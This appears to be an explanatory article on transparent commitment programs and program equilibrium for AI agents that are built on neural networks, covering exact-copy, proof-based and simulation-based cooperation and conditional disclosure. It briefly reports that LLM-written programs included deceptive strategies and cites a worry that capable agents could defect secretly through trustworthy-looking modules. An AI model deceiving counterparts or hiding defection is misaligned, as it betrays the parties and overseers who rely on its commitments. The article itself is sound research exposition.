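# Transparent Commitment Programs for Opaque Learned Agents

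## What is a transparent commitment program, and why would an opaque agent use one?

A transparent commitment program is a short, readable program that makes an agent's strategic decisions and that other agents can inspect before deciding whether to rely on it. The agent might be software that buys, sells or negotiates for a company. Much of its skill may come from a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters set by training. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the agent will treat its counterpart, the party it deals with. The program partly solves this problem by setting out in plain text how the agent responds to its counterpart. It calls the network (the learned component) for narrower jobs such as forecasting a price.

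The theory behind such programs comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Software agents interest game theorists because they may be able to show each other their full decision rules, which people cannot do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists features that may make AI agents strategically different from humans, and the first is the ability to choose actions based on each other's source code.

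### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is a game that two players, Row and Column, play once. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection "strictly dominates" cooperation, and the same is true for Column. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

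Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes the condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone (5 here), R (reward) is for joint cooperation (3), P (punishment) is for joint defection (1) and S ("sucker") is for cooperating alone (0). For the argument to work, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

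Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a version from computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their disks, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open.

Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. The player who made the promise still gets more by breaking it.

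### Commitment by readable program

The players lack a credible commitment. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes commitment mechanisms as ways for an agent to bind itself more strongly to a future action such that outsiders can believe it. The standard example is the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can see that only they can still swerve to avoid a crash. The visibility matters as much as the binding, because throwing the wheel out unseen would only make a crash more likely.

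In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a plain commitment of this kind backfires. If Row binds itself to cooperate no matter what, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects and Row gets 0. Row needs to commit instead to a rule that makes its cooperation depend on Column's.

Rules that refer to each other can fail to determine a single outcome, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a Row player whose rule is to do the same as Column, and a Column player whose rule is to do the opposite of Row. No pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both players' rule is to imitate the other, two outcomes satisfy the rules and nothing determines which one occurs. An older worry is that a rule is merely an intention, which a player may well ignore if they would gain by doing so.

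Tennenholtz's solution has the players hand their rules to a computer as programs, and the computer runs them. He builds on an observation of John von Neumann's from the 1940s: a program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare with other files. Each player can therefore submit this:

```
if the other player's program is identical to this program:
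    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The program compares its counterpart's text with its own, so it doesn't have to predict what the counterpart will do. This comparison always finishes, so the circularity does not arise. A later article with a similar title, *Program equilibrium*, credits J. V. Howard with a forerunner, a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when its input matched its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

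Suppose both players submit the exact-copy program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so Column's program defects and Row gets 1 at best and 0 at worst, a loss of at least 2.

The general definitions follow the same pattern. A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and has each player submit a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p₁ ‖ p₂) for the action that program p₁ takes when it reads p₂. If u₁ is player 1's payoff in the ordinary game, then player 1's payoff in the program game is

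U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁( run(p₁ ‖ p₂), run(p₂ ‖ p₁) ),

and likewise for player 2. The definition assumes that every program halts and returns an action. A pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program alone: U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every program p₁ that player 1 could have chosen, with the same condition for player 2.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes this as an upper and a lower game. Each designer's move in the upper game is to choose an agent, and the chosen agents then play the lower game. The agents need not be software. A company that reads another's bylaws before signing a contract is in much the same position.

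Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same holds for every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. The exact-copy program is also very narrow. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it "a poor citizen" because it defects against an agent that behaves identically but whose code is formatted differently or written in another language. A single extra space lowers each player's payoff from 3 to 1. Later work has found less brittle programs, and "folk theorems" describe the full range of outcomes that program equilibria can sustain, but the exact-copy program is enough to show how a text can serve as a commitment.

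### Why one network cannot simply read another

All of this assumes a decision rule that fits in a few readable lines. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) observes that a learned agent's closest equivalent to source code is its parameters, or weights. The same paper says that full transparency is often unrealistic, and that learning agents struggle to reach cooperation even when they have it. A counterpart who obtained the weights would learn little from them. According to Levine, even the engineers who design current AI systems can often follow the systems' reasoning only by reading the text they produce while working through a problem.

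It is difficult for one neural network to take another's weights as input. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this difficulty a "representational bottleneck" and divide it into two obstacles. The first is size. If agent A's network takes agent B's weights as input, it needs room for millions or billions of numbers. But B's network must also take in A's weights, so it has to grow to fit the enlarged A, then A's has to grow to fit the enlarged B, and so on with no natural end.

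The other obstacle is that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. Reordering the units inside a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Training runs that start from different random values can also arrive at similar behaviour with very different weights. A network that reads other networks would have to learn to ignore all these differences, and Lin and colleagues saw no viable way to do that.

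An exact-copy test on weights would have the same problem, because it would reject an equivalent network whose neurons are in a different order. It would work between exact copies, since comparing two files byte by byte doesn't require understanding either one. But the commitment would then lie in the line of code that does the comparing, which is a small readable program outside the network.

A trained network may still have something like commitments. After practising thousands of negotiations, it might reliably retaliate against partners who cheat, even though no identifiable part of it states this policy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that commitments may be implicit in a network's parameters, but doubt that independently trained agents could recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately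 coordinated.

Leskelä explains that early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would rest on compact principles of intelligence, so that two such systems could check each other's source code. Progress has instead come mostly from training in large and complex environments, and the resulting systems may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. They may even understand each other less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, and separately trained systems have no such history in common. Even a much more intelligent system might still be unable to understand another system by inspecting it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but Leskelä points out that years of work on its wiring had still left most of its workings unexplained.

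Perhaps capable agents could rebuild themselves, or their successors, in a more legible form. Leskelä thinks this possible. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* raises the matter of cost: if more transparent successors are difficult and slow to design, agents under competitive pressure may put the job off. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

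### The proposal, and where the learned part enters

An easier approach is to leave the network as it is and put the commitment in a separate mechanism. Leskelä discusses simple automatic devices whose workings anyone can see, such as Cold War systems that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Such devices are credible but very inflexible, and Leskelä expects that they could not express most of the interesting contracts.

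A commitment program, or wrapper, is meant to keep the legibility of the simple device while using the network for flexibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda mentions a similar approach, "deploying subagents that are bound to auditable instructions", among the ways AIs might commit credibly.

Take an agent that sells goods on its owner's behalf. Its commitment program might read as follows.

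```
ACCEPTED = read_file("accepted_programs")    # published with this program
LOW, HIGH = 40, 60

def trade(counterpart_program, item):
    if counterpart_program in ACCEPTED:
        guess = price_network(item)          # learned component
        price = max(LOW, min(HIGH, guess))   # clip to the range 40 to 60
        return price
    else:
        return "no deal"
```

The program first checks whether the counterpart's program is on a list of texts that the owner has approved. If it is, the program runs the network to get a price and clips that price to the range 40 to 60, so 52 stays 52, 75 becomes 60, and 12 becomes 40. If it isn't, the program returns "no deal" without running the network. The list is less strict than the exact-copy test, since it can admit any number of different programs. It is published in a separate file because two programs could not each contain the other's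 full text, as each would have to be longer than the other.

If the program runs as written, a listed counterpart will get a price from 40 to 60 whatever number the network produces. A buyer can learn this from these lines without learning how the network values goods. This is a guarantee, a property of the agent's behaviour that holds for every output of the learned component. A buyer who values the item at 70 knows from the guarantee alone that the trade is worthwhile, because any price in the range leaves a gain of at least 10. A buyer who values it at 50 still has to consider what the network might produce, because the price could be above 50.

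In the trading agent, the network chooses within limits that the program sets. Any number from 40 to 60 becomes the agent's decision, and the program intervenes only when the number falls outside that range. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a similar design for one of their algorithms. They would keep its written structure, which tests how the counterpart behaves, and replace the hard-coded lines that output a decision with learned strategies.

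A stricter design lets the learned component supply only inputs to a written rule. The network might estimate the probability that an item is genuine, and the rule would offer the item at 50 if the estimate exceeded 0.9 and refuse to trade otherwise. An error in the estimate can still lead to the wrong outcome, but the only possible outcomes are the two written in the rule.

The learned component can also write the program and take no part in running it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), large language models submit programs in place of actions. Lin and colleagues have a language model read the counterpart's code and write a program in reply, then refine that program using feedback from test runs. If the finished program calls no network, the counterpart can judge it from its text alone, without understanding the model that wrote it. The text may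 still be hard to judge, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found deceptive strategies among the programs their models produced.

Publishing the program may reveal too much, whichever design the owner picks. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a counterpart who reads an agent's full source code may also learn the agent's private information without revealing any of its own. They suggest a modular architecture, in which a player exposes the code that governs its strategy and keeps the code for its private information closed. Suppose the item cost the seller 35. If the published code included that figure, a buyer could bargain down towards it. The seller can hide the figure in the closed module that contains the price network, although the published range still reveals that the seller would accept 40.

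The suggestion assumes that the modules stay separate. Leskelä is sceptical of this for capable agents in a complex world, and suspects that they would find ways to defect secretly through modules that look trustworthy. This doubt applies less to ten lines of code than to an entire mind built from modules, but it still applies, because `price_network` is also a module and the buyer cannot see inside it.

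## What can agents achieve by reading each other's programs?

### The folk theorems

The exact-copy program sustains mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, called a "folk theorem" after a similar result about repeated games. Under this theorem, a set of payoffs, one per player, can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are feasible and individually rational.

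Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies produces them. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks among its actions with fixed probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs of 3 each are feasible, but payoffs of 4 each are not.

Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax value. This is what a player ends up with when the others do their best to hold its payoff down and it replies as well as it can:

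vᵢ = min over the others' strategies s₋ᵢ of ( max over player i's strategies sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ).

Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Column minimizes this by never cooperating, so Row's minimax value is 1. By symmetry, so is Column's. Program equilibria can therefore sustain any feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get at least 1.

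That includes some lopsided deals. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates two-thirds of the time, Row gets 2 and Column gets about 3.67. To sustain this, both players submit the same text, which contains the target strategies and a punishment for each player who might deviate:

```
if the other player's program differs from this one:
    play the strategy that holds that player to its minimax value
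else:
    play this player's part of the target
```

If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1, so Row does better by keeping its payoff of 2. With more players, everyone else punishes the player whose program text differs. No equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player less than 1, because a program that always defects earns at least that much against any other program.

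Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, and this limits what they can achieve in some games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, use this example:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players could flip a coin to decide who gets the 10, for an average of 5 each. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. When each fights with probability p, each gets 2p² + 10p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = ⅝. Kalai and colleagues report the same 3⅛ as the best equal payoff for Tennenholtz's programs in a close variant of this game.

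Their own model replaces programs with commitment devices, abstract objects that each fix a player's action as a function of the other player's device. This avoids circularity because a device responds to the other device rather than to the action it produces. In one of their examples, a divorce has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers, and tough ones are always aggressive. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

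To simulate a shared coin, each player attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to its device. The devices add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, Row fights and Column relinquishes; otherwise they do the reverse. As long as Column draws its number uniformly, the result is uniform whatever number Row picks, so Row can't change the odds. If a player asks for a different lottery, the fallback is that the other player fights, and the player who asked gets at most 2.

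Kalai and colleagues show that, with this method, players in any finite two-player game can reach every individually rational payoff that a shared lottery could produce. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

Neither theorem predicts which of the many equilibria will occur. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect the parties to need some discussion beforehand, even if it isn't binding.

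### Why matching texts is not enough

The exact-copy program punishes any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference doesn't affect behaviour. Tennenholtz's general construction is even more brittle, because the target and all the punishments must also match.

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, the economists Peters and Szentes (2012) study contracts that refer to other contracts. One of their examples is a state that exempts another state's residents from tax if the other state has a reciprocal law. A modeller could get cooperation by offering the players a short menu of unconditional contracts plus one "reciprocal contract". In the working paper, Peters and Szentes (2009) object that this restricts the menu to get the desired outcome. They want the equilibrium to persist when players can write a much wider range of contracts, so they allow any contract definable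 in a formal language of arithmetic. They still get a folk theorem, although the range of outcomes can shrink when players have private information.

Such restrictions can have a legitimate purpose. Celik and Peters explain in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that some papers limit the available contracts to prevent an infinite regress of contracts referring to contracts.

Peters and Szentes's language also handles differences in wording, because a contract can require the other contract to represent a particular function, however it is written. No ordinary program can check this in general, and Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) classes Peters and Szentes's agents as non-computable. Their solution works as a theory of contracts, but software agents need a test of behaviour that a computer can run. Researchers have proposed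 two, one based on proof and the other on simulation.

### Cooperation by proof

The proof-based approach replaces "is your text the same as mine?" with "can I prove that you will cooperate with me?" Bárász and colleagues developed it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), for idealised agents with unlimited time and memory. Critch and colleagues study a version with a limited search, which they call DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

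```
def DUPOC(other_program):
    search all possible proofs of up to k characters
    if one proves "other_program cooperates with DUPOC":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The program refers to itself, which is possible even without direct access to its own source code. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programs without such access can be quines, programs that reproduce their own text.

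DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system cannot prove the false statement that this program will cooperate. Soundness also prevents any program from exploiting DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only when it has found a proof that the other program will cooperate too.

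Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", for some particular X. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove X itself. Here X is "both programs cooperate". Anyone can read off from the code that a short enough proof of cooperation would cause cooperation, so the condition holds. The argument runs as follows, leaving aside the limit on proof length:

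1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The proof system can confirm that this proof exists, and combining that fact with Ψ yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Programs that find a proof of cooperation cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate. But this is just what Ψ asserts, so Ψ is true.
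4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof of Ψ. By Ψ, both programs cooperate.

Critch showed that a version of this argument still works when proofs have a maximum length. DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of programs, including ones with different text or in other languages, as long as they reward cooperation that is easy to verify. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, because DUPOC defects against any program that defects against it, so a player who switches to such a program gets 1 instead of 3.

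The same logic can produce mutual defection. When two copies of CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") meet, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC, since it cooperates by default.

Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If both programs start with a known proof of cooperation, they finish almost at once, but a ready-made proof helps less the more their code differs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) models a game that reduces players' payoffs according to how long their programs run.

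Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in 2026 for a specific proof system and any search limit k. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues designed the proof system so that swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because no program can exploit DUPOC. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates by default. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

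The team formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. Some match-ups remain unresolved because one program would have to prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails. Whether such proofs are short enough depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated which equilibria a population of programs might reach if programs with higher payoffs became more common. With eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and one that always defects, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. The result is encouraging, but it depends on which programs the researchers included.

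### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its counterpart will do by running it. The obvious difficulty is that the counterpart may be doing the same, so that A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

```
def simulation_program(other_program):
    with probability ε:
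        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run other_program against simulation_program
        copy the action it takes
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, there are 19 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on up to the top. Both programs therefore cooperate every time, even though each does so unconditionally only 5% of the time.

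A program that always defects gains a little from that 5%, but its average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In his program, the move to copy comes from a simulation, and the players meet only once.

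The original program may run forever with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, the number of simulations can grow faster than the ε rule ends them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call the result a "hydra" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. The chance that the process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05, by the formula in the appendix to the paper's full version (2024).

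Their improved program sets its simulation depth in advance. It receives a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is three, it simulates all the programs at depths zero, one and two by giving them the same list with the first few numbers removed. Each simulation is therefore shallower than the program running it, and the process ends with probability 1. It can still take very long because the same simulations recur many times. Storing and reusing their results keeps the average running time manageable.

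The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on where their random numbers come from. If all the players' programs read the same list of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues get essentially the full folk theorem for any number of players. The programs can then sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimax value, including outcomes that need a shared lottery.

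With separate lists of random draws, programs that simulate each other fall short even of Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with the gold can get 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. With exact-copy programs, the threat of two lawyers is enough to sustain cooperation. With simulation, though, a pirate can submit a program that defects on three-quarters of its random draws. The other pirates' simulations detect this at most three-quarters of the time, and since their draws are independent, one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't. The cheating pirate averages more than 10 whatever punishment they choose. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no program that learns about the others only by running them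 can sustain full cooperation in this game.

Better simulation can still help in other games. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 then gains by cheating occasionally. If its program keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 2 receives the money with probability 0.75 and keeps $3 of it on average, for an expected payoff of $2.25. It would earn $2 by always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, the probability of receiving the money falls to 0.5625 and player 2's expected payoff to about $1.69, so player 2 does better by always returning $4.

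### When the program calls a network

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output, whereas simulation only requires running it. Critch and colleagues accept this limitation of DUPOC but also see an advantage in it. DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify that its counterpart will cooperate, which gives designers a reason to write clear programs instead of "spaghetti code".

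How serious this problem is depends on where the program uses the network. The trading program introduced earlier clips the network's price to a fixed range, so proving that a listed counterpart will get a price in that range requires knowing only that the network returns a number.

Now suppose the program let a network decide whom to trust:

```
if trust_network(counterpart_program) > 0.9:
    cooperate
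else:
    defect
```

A proof that this program cooperates has to establish what the network outputs for a particular input. In principle, one can always do this by writing out the whole calculation step by step, and Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a proof in this sense. But a network with a billion parameters may do a billion or more multiplications in a single run, so a proof that listed them all would be far too long for any realistic search to find.

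A simulating program could run `trust_network` without understanding it, but it would need a copy or some other way to run it. This requirement conflicts with DiGiovanni and Clifton's suggestion of keeping private information in a closed module, since a counterpart cannot simulate a module it does not have. Deeper simulation also takes more compute, because each new level may require running a large network again.

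Simulation also gives weaker assurance. If the network's output varies at random, a few runs give only an estimate of how often it cooperates, and the $3 game shows that a counterpart can profit from the error in that estimate. The method also assumes that the network behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real interaction. In Cooper and colleagues' model, the simulated programs cannot tell the difference, but a network that takes in other information, such as the date or the state of an account, might be able to.

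## How can an agent disclose private information only to those who commit in return?

So far, every player has known what each outcome was worth to everyone, but real negotiators usually don't. In the trading example, the seller knows that the item cost 35, the buyer knows the most it would pay, and each has a reason to keep its figure private. As a result, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, under broad conditions, this will sometimes happen when a buyer and a seller have private valuations.

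Publishing the figure is risky because the counterpart can use it against its owner. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose having the commitment program release the information only to players whose own programs commit them to use it in an agreed way. They were the first to study program equilibrium under private information.

### Why private information can lead to war

War is costly, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon argued that essentially only two mechanisms can explain why rational states fail to reach one. Either they have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to uphold the settlement.

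DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with a model adapted from work by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but fighting reduces both sides' payoffs. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

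| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2's average payoff from war | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Country 1's average payoff from war | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Country 1 offers 0.2 | Country 2 accepts, country 1 keeps 0.8 | War, country 1 gets 0.2 |
| Country 1 offers 0.6 | Country 2 accepts, country 1 keeps 0.4 | Country 2 accepts, country 1 keeps 0.4 |

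The offer of 0.6 is safe but expensive. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer earns country 1 an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. That is more than 0.4 whenever q is below two-thirds. The general threshold, which DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, take from Slantchev and Tarar, is

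q < (p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak armies' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war.

Below the threshold, country 1 makes the low offer and a strong country 2 fights. The war leaves country 1 with 0.2 and country 2 with 0.6 on average, so it destroys 0.2 of value. Both would have done better with a split of 0.3 for country 1 and 0.7 for country 2. Country 2 can't get this split by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country 2 would announce the same thing.

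### Unraveling, and why it sometimes fails

Suppose that country 2 can prove its strength by letting in inspectors. Economists have found that when people can prove what they know, they often end up disclosing all of it, a process called unraveling. For example, if ten sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a buyer who can't tell the goods apart will pay the average, 5.5. The seller of the best good therefore shows a certificate and gets 10. The buyer now knows that the uncertified goods are worth 5 on average, so the seller with a 9 also shows a certificate. This continues until only the worst good lacks a certificate, and the buyer can infer that it is worth 1.

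The same reasoning would prevent the war if strength were country 2's only secret. A strong country has no reason to refuse inspection, so country 1 can treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. With the numbers above, a strong country 2 is indifferent between disclosing and refusing, because once country 1 knows country 2 is strong, it offers exactly the 0.6 that country 2 would get from fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a strong country would disclose.

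Unraveling can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if the counterpart can't tell whether a silent party had any proof to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on another obstacle: the proof may also reveal something else. In their model, country 2 also has a weak point in one of two locations, and inspectors who assess the army will find it. Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on the right location, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.1, but if it attacks the wrong one, it loses 0.15. Without inspection, country 1 would have to guess between the two and would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack.

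If a strong country 2 opens its bases, it gets an offer of 0.6, accepts it, and then loses 0.1 to country 1's sneak attack after the inspection, leaving it with 0.5. If it stays closed and fights, it gets 0.6. It therefore stays closed, and country 1 can no longer read a refusal as a sign of weakness. A promise not to attack would solve the problem if country 1 kept it, but country 1 has no reason to do so once the inspectors have reported back.

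*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of cases in which the informed party prefers the other side to stay uninformed. For example, a fully informed counterpart might leave the informed party with only what it could get by walking away, as country 1 does with its offer of 0.6. Under some further assumptions, voluntary disclosure can achieve virtually the same payoffs as committing in advance to a disclosure rule. Voluntary disclosure can also leave the informed party worse off than if it had no evidence to show. This suggests that country 2 would gain little by committing only to what it will disclose. It needs country 1 to commit to what happens after the disclosure.

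Country 2 could also avoid the war if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, but partial disclosure isn't always enough. The 2022 version of the paper has a second model in which a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, with stronger warriors camping higher up. An invader has to guess where to drop its paratroopers, and the village wants them to land as high as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the invader's best guess is about 0.38, so only villages with warriors stronger than that gain by disclosing. About 62% of possible camps stay secret, and all of those villages end up fighting. For villages with a strength between about 0.18 and 0.38, a peaceful split would have been better for both sides.

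### Devices that decide what to disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution extends the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, which fix a player's action as a function of the other players' devices. In the extended version, a device also fixes what the player discloses. The underlying game is Bayesian, so each player has private information, called its type. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution known to all players, the common prior, and each player sees only its own type. In the war model, country 2's type consists of its strength and the location of its weak point.

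After learning its type, each player i submits a device containing two functions:

- The response function rᵢ takes the other players' devices and a random signal c that everyone can see, and returns player i's action.
- The disclosure function yᵢ takes the other players' devices and returns a 1 or a 0 for each of those players. A player marked 1 learns player i's exact type, and a player marked 0 learns nothing.

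The action can depend on whatever types the other players have disclosed. To sustain a particular target outcome, all the players submit devices from an agreed set, which work like this:

```
for each other player:
    if that player's device is the agreed one:
        disclose my type to that player
    else:
        disclose nothing to that player

if every other device is the agreed one:
    play my part of the target, given everyone's types
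else:
    play my part of the punishment
```

In the war model, country 2's device opens its bases only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offer 0.7 if country 2 is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and never to attack the weak point. If country 1 submits a different device, country 2's device keeps the bases closed and rejects every offer. If country 2 submits a different device, country 1's device offers it nothing.

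This seems circular because country 2 discloses only if country 1 commits, and country 1's offer depends on what country 2 discloses. Each device avoids the circularity by reacting to the other device rather than to its output, as the devices of Kalai and colleagues do.

### What the devices can achieve

The folk theorem in the previous section covered payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. With private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a version called "interim" individual rationality, because it applies once each player has learned its own type but not the others'. Let xⱼ(tⱼ) be what player j expects from the target when its type is tⱼ. The target is interim individually rational if, for each player j, the other players have a punishment τ₋ⱼ such that, for every type tⱼ,

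xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over actions aⱼ of E[ uⱼ(t, (aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ)) ],

where E is the average over the other players' types, given tⱼ. A single punishment has to work against every type of player j, so the others can use it without knowing which type they face.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an equilibrium of the device game can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. This includes every interim individually rational outcome that is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

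The first step of the proof is to check that the devices always have the information they need. If every player submits the agreed device, the devices all disclose their players' types to each other, so they have the types they need to play the target. If player j submits something else, the other devices still disclose to one another and can coordinate a punishment based on their combined information. They disclose nothing to player j, which matters because the punishment may work only if j doesn't know the other players' types.

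Finally, player j can't gain by switching. Whatever its new device does, player j ends up taking some action against the punishment τ₋ⱼ, and by the inequality above, this earns it no more on average than the target would have. In the war model, a strong country 2 that switches gets 0.6 from war instead of 0.7, and a weak one gets 0.2 instead of 0.3. If country 1 switches, country 2 rejects its offers, and country 1 gets 0.1 less on average than under the agreement.

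Conversely, no equilibrium can give the players payoffs outside this set. A player can always decline to commit. The other players' devices can react to that choice but not to the action the player then takes, so the player can choose its best reply to whatever they do. If the target gave some type less than this reply would earn, a player of that type would decline.

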